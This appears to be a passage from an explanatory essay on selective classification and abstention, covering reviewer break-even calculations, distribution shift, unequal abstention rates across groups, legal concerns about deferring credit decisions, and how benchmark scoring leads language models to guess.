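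Reviewers also make mistakes. In the 2019 skin cancer competition, dermatologists were right on 26% of the images whose diagnosis was missing from the training data. Reviewers who did that well on the 950 flagged outliers, and made no mistakes on familiar inputs, would prevent 247 errors, so abstaining would be worthwhile only if one error were at least as bad as about 24 reviews. If they also misclassified 5% of the 4,950 familiar inputs, they would add about 248 errors, and abstaining would not be worthwhile however bad an error was. A reviewer who can order a biopsy should do better than one who only looks at a photograph. Kalai and Kanade also mention a more expensive test or a more elaborate model as alternatives to a human decision.

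The classifier's mistakes on familiar inputs have the opposite effect. If it would misclassify 10% of the flagged familiar inputs, perfect reviewers would prevent another 495 errors, and the break-even point would fall to about four reviews per error prevented.

### Abstaining or generalising

The example assumes that the classifier is wrong about every out-of-distribution input. That holds for inputs from a new class, but under covariate shift every input still belongs to one of the training classes, so abstaining can discard a correct prediction.

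Li and colleagues argue that developers have to choose between generalising to shifted inputs and detecting them. Many users would rather have a model that copes with noisy images or scans from another hospital than one that only flags them, and developers design image networks accordingly. A convolutional network, for example, responds in much the same way when an object moves within the frame, and training on altered copies of images teaches a network to ignore other changes. It makes little sense to use such a network's outputs to detect those changes. Some ways of improving detection also make generalisation worse, as outlier exposure did on shifted images of known classes. If a hospital buys a new scanner and its detector rejects every scan, the hospital can't use its classifier, even if the classifier would have been right 95% of the time.

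The strongest argument for abstaining is that better generalisation doesn't help with a new class, and can make things worse. The more differences between images a network ignores, the more likely it is to ignore the one that sets a new class apart. Also, if the clinic's records contain no feverish patients, nobody has measured how accurate the model's predictions are for them.

I think these arguments conflict less than they seem to, because both depend on how often the classifier would be wrong about the inputs it rejects. Suppose the classifier is 90% accurate on the flagged inputs that belong to known classes. If new classes make up 5% of the flagged inputs, it would be wrong on 14.5% of all flagged inputs. If they make up 60%, it would be wrong on 64%. At c = 0.2, with reviewers who are always right, the classifier should answer in the first case and abstain in the second.

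An input's distance from the training data does not show which case applies. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied small language models that choose from a list of options, such as the possible intents of a customer's message. They tried including an input's distance from familiar ones in the score used to decide when to abstain, but left it out of their final design. Distance was correlated with errors on some shifted data, such as messages with many possible intents. It was not a useful sign of errors on an easy dataset with new classes, or on knowledge questions that looked familiar but that the models got wrong with high confidence.

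Saeed and colleagues' final score instead used signs of uncertainty in the model's output. They set its threshold on labelled data, aiming for at most 10% of answers to be wrong. On shifted data, the error rate still exceeded 10% in 3 to 5 of 27 tests with this learned score, compared with 5 to 15 with a threshold on confidence alone, set the same way. They acknowledge that the 10% limit cannot be guaranteed for shifts that the labelled data do not represent.

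The most useful information is therefore a random sample of flagged inputs with their correct labels. With 50 labels, an estimated error rate of 14.5% has a standard error of about five percentage points, which is small enough to rule out an error rate of 64% but not one of 10%. With 400 labels, the standard error falls to 1.8 points. The developer also needs to know how accurate the reviewers are on the same inputs, how much harm a wrong answer does, and whether anyone can reverse it.

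A sample like this helps a hospital with a new scanner, because next month's scans will resemble this month's. It helps much less with self-driving cars, which Li and colleagues cite as a case where the unfamiliar inputs differ each time. A fast-moving car also has to do something while its classifier abstains, so whether abstaining is better than an imperfect prediction depends on whether the car has a safe default action.

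Reviewers' labels for flagged inputs can become training data, a benefit that the break-even calculation leaves out. A new disease that turns up often enough can become its own class. Kalai and Kanade warn that abstention should not be an excuse for failing to collect representative data.

### Who gets no answer

Even when abstaining makes a classifier more accurate on average, most of the gain may go to people it already served well. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested confidence thresholds on five image and text datasets. In each, a feature that usually goes with the label can mislead the classifier. For example, doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a classifier trained on chest X-rays may learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients with fluid and no tube, who are most likely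 to need treatment.

On MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, accuracy for the worst-performing group rose from 65% to 75% when the classifier answered only half the inputs instead of all of them. Accuracy for the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs used to test recognition of hair colour, accuracy for the worst group fell as the confidence required to answer rose, because the classifier was more likely to be wrong about people in that group when it was more confident.

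An invented example shows how one threshold can have such different effects. Confidence here means half the size of the log-odds, so it is zero for a 50% prediction. Each prediction's score is its confidence if it is right, and minus its confidence if it is wrong. In each group, the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier abstains when its confidence is below 1.

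| Average score in the group | Accuracy, always answering | Accuracy, with abstention | Answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

Abstention removes the scores near zero and leaves the two tails. In the last group, the tail of confident errors is larger, so abstention lowers accuracy. The gap between the first two groups also grows, from 24 to 27 points, and the second group gets fewer answers. Jones and colleagues proved that for a broad family of symmetric curves, including this one, accuracy without abstention determines whether a higher threshold raises or lowers accuracy.

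They then trained classifiers to be about equally accurate on every group before any abstention. Abstaining improved these classifiers' accuracy on all the groups. The training method requires a group label for each training example, and developers don't always have those labels.

Changing the confidence score is an easier remedy, but it does not work reliably. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) tested three models that classify images by comparing them with text descriptions. One dataset, Waterbirds, shows water birds and land birds against backgrounds of water or land. The study applied a single confidence threshold to all groups of images, aiming for an answer rate of 80%. When the confidence score was the margin between the top two class scores, the lowest group answer rate was 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall rate, depending on the model. This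 was partly because the margin changed with the background as well as the bird.

Using the largest class score instead reduced the gap to between 4 and 6 points, while the error rate among all answers rose by about 2 points. But on NICO++, which shows 60 kinds of object in six settings, the same change raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points. Sahoo and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the margin, which evens out answer rates by making abstention less informed. For one of the three models on NICO++, some amount of noise matched or beat the largest class score on both the gap and the overall error rate.

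A developer could instead limit the error rate separately for each group. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) does this, and warns that a group on which the model makes more errors will then always get fewer answers. If abstention means slower service, people in that group will face delays more often.

Abstention rates are not always this uneven. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied models that predict whether pupils will answer mathematics questions correctly and abstain on about 20% of cases. The rate was between 19% and 22% for girls, boys and pupils who did not state a gender. It rose with age, from 15–18% in the younger year groups to 22–29% in the older ones. The paper attributes the rise to harder questions, which seems plausible, but it did not test this directly.

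### Handing the decision to a person

Withholding a prediction helps only if the person decides better without it. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, think it is often unwarranted to assume that the person will. They analyse two uses under UK law, consumer credit and predictions of reoffending. In both, the outcome has not happened yet, and a loan officer or judge has no better access to it than the model does.

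Abstention also splits loan applicants into two tracks. Most get a quick decision with help from the model, while the rest wait longer and depend on an individual loan officer's judgement. If the lender has less data on a minority group, its members will be sent to the slower track more often, even when they are as creditworthy as other applicants. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could amount to unlawful discrimination under the Equality Act 2010, even though the same threshold applies to everyone.

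They prefer what they call selective friction, in which the person always sees the prediction, with a yellow flag if the model is uncertain. They think this is easier to defend legally, but say it is unclear whether it leads to better decisions. In studies they review, people often followed wrong recommendations, and adding an explanation made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

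I think the case for showing the prediction is much weaker when the input comes from a new class. Sargeant and colleagues base the flag on entropy, which for two classes runs from 0 when the prediction is certain to 1 when each class has a probability of 50%. The clinic's feverish patient, with a 98% probability of disease 2, has an entropy of 0.14 and would probably get no flag. Even with a flag, the doctor would start from a diagnosis that can't be right. It would be more useful to report that the patient resembles neither disease, as an empty prediction set does.

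In the example with 5,900 abstentions, the classifier would have been right about 84% of the flagged inputs. Reviewers who also see its predictions may notice this and start approving the predictions without checking them properly. They would then miss the outliers the detector was meant to catch.

### Language models and agents

A language model can answer "I don't know", but many guess instead. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame this partly on grading. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong one or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score. They propose changing how the main benchmarks are scored. For example, if a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. Artificial Analysis (2025) launched a benchmark that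 scores models from −100 to 100 by subtracting wrong answers from right ones, with no penalty for abstaining. The best models scored only slightly above 0 in November 2025. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), which leaves out questions that had become too easy, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54. Claude Fable 5.1 gets the most answers right, 68%, but scores 46, which implies that it gets about 22% wrong. Gemini's published figures imply about 59% right and 5% wrong. A low rate of wrong answers is not enough by itself. On the previous version, *AA-Omniscience*, the model least likely to give a wrong answer when it lacked the right one was MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

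*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reasoning models were worse at abstaining on unanswerable questions than ordinary versions of the same models. Agents, which take actions as well as answer questions, can also ask for help or stop. In a project that began with *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Plaut and colleagues trained game-playing agents on levels where a coin always lay by the right-hand wall, so the agents could not learn whether the goal was the coin or the wall. When the coin was elsewhere, sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar inputs missed the change. A simple rule, to ask for help after a long time on one level, worked better. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), Bonagiri, Plaut and colleagues told language-model agents that they could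 quit, and should if they could not rule out harmful consequences. On scales from 0 to 3, the agents' safety scores rose by 0.4 and their helpfulness scores fell by 0.03.
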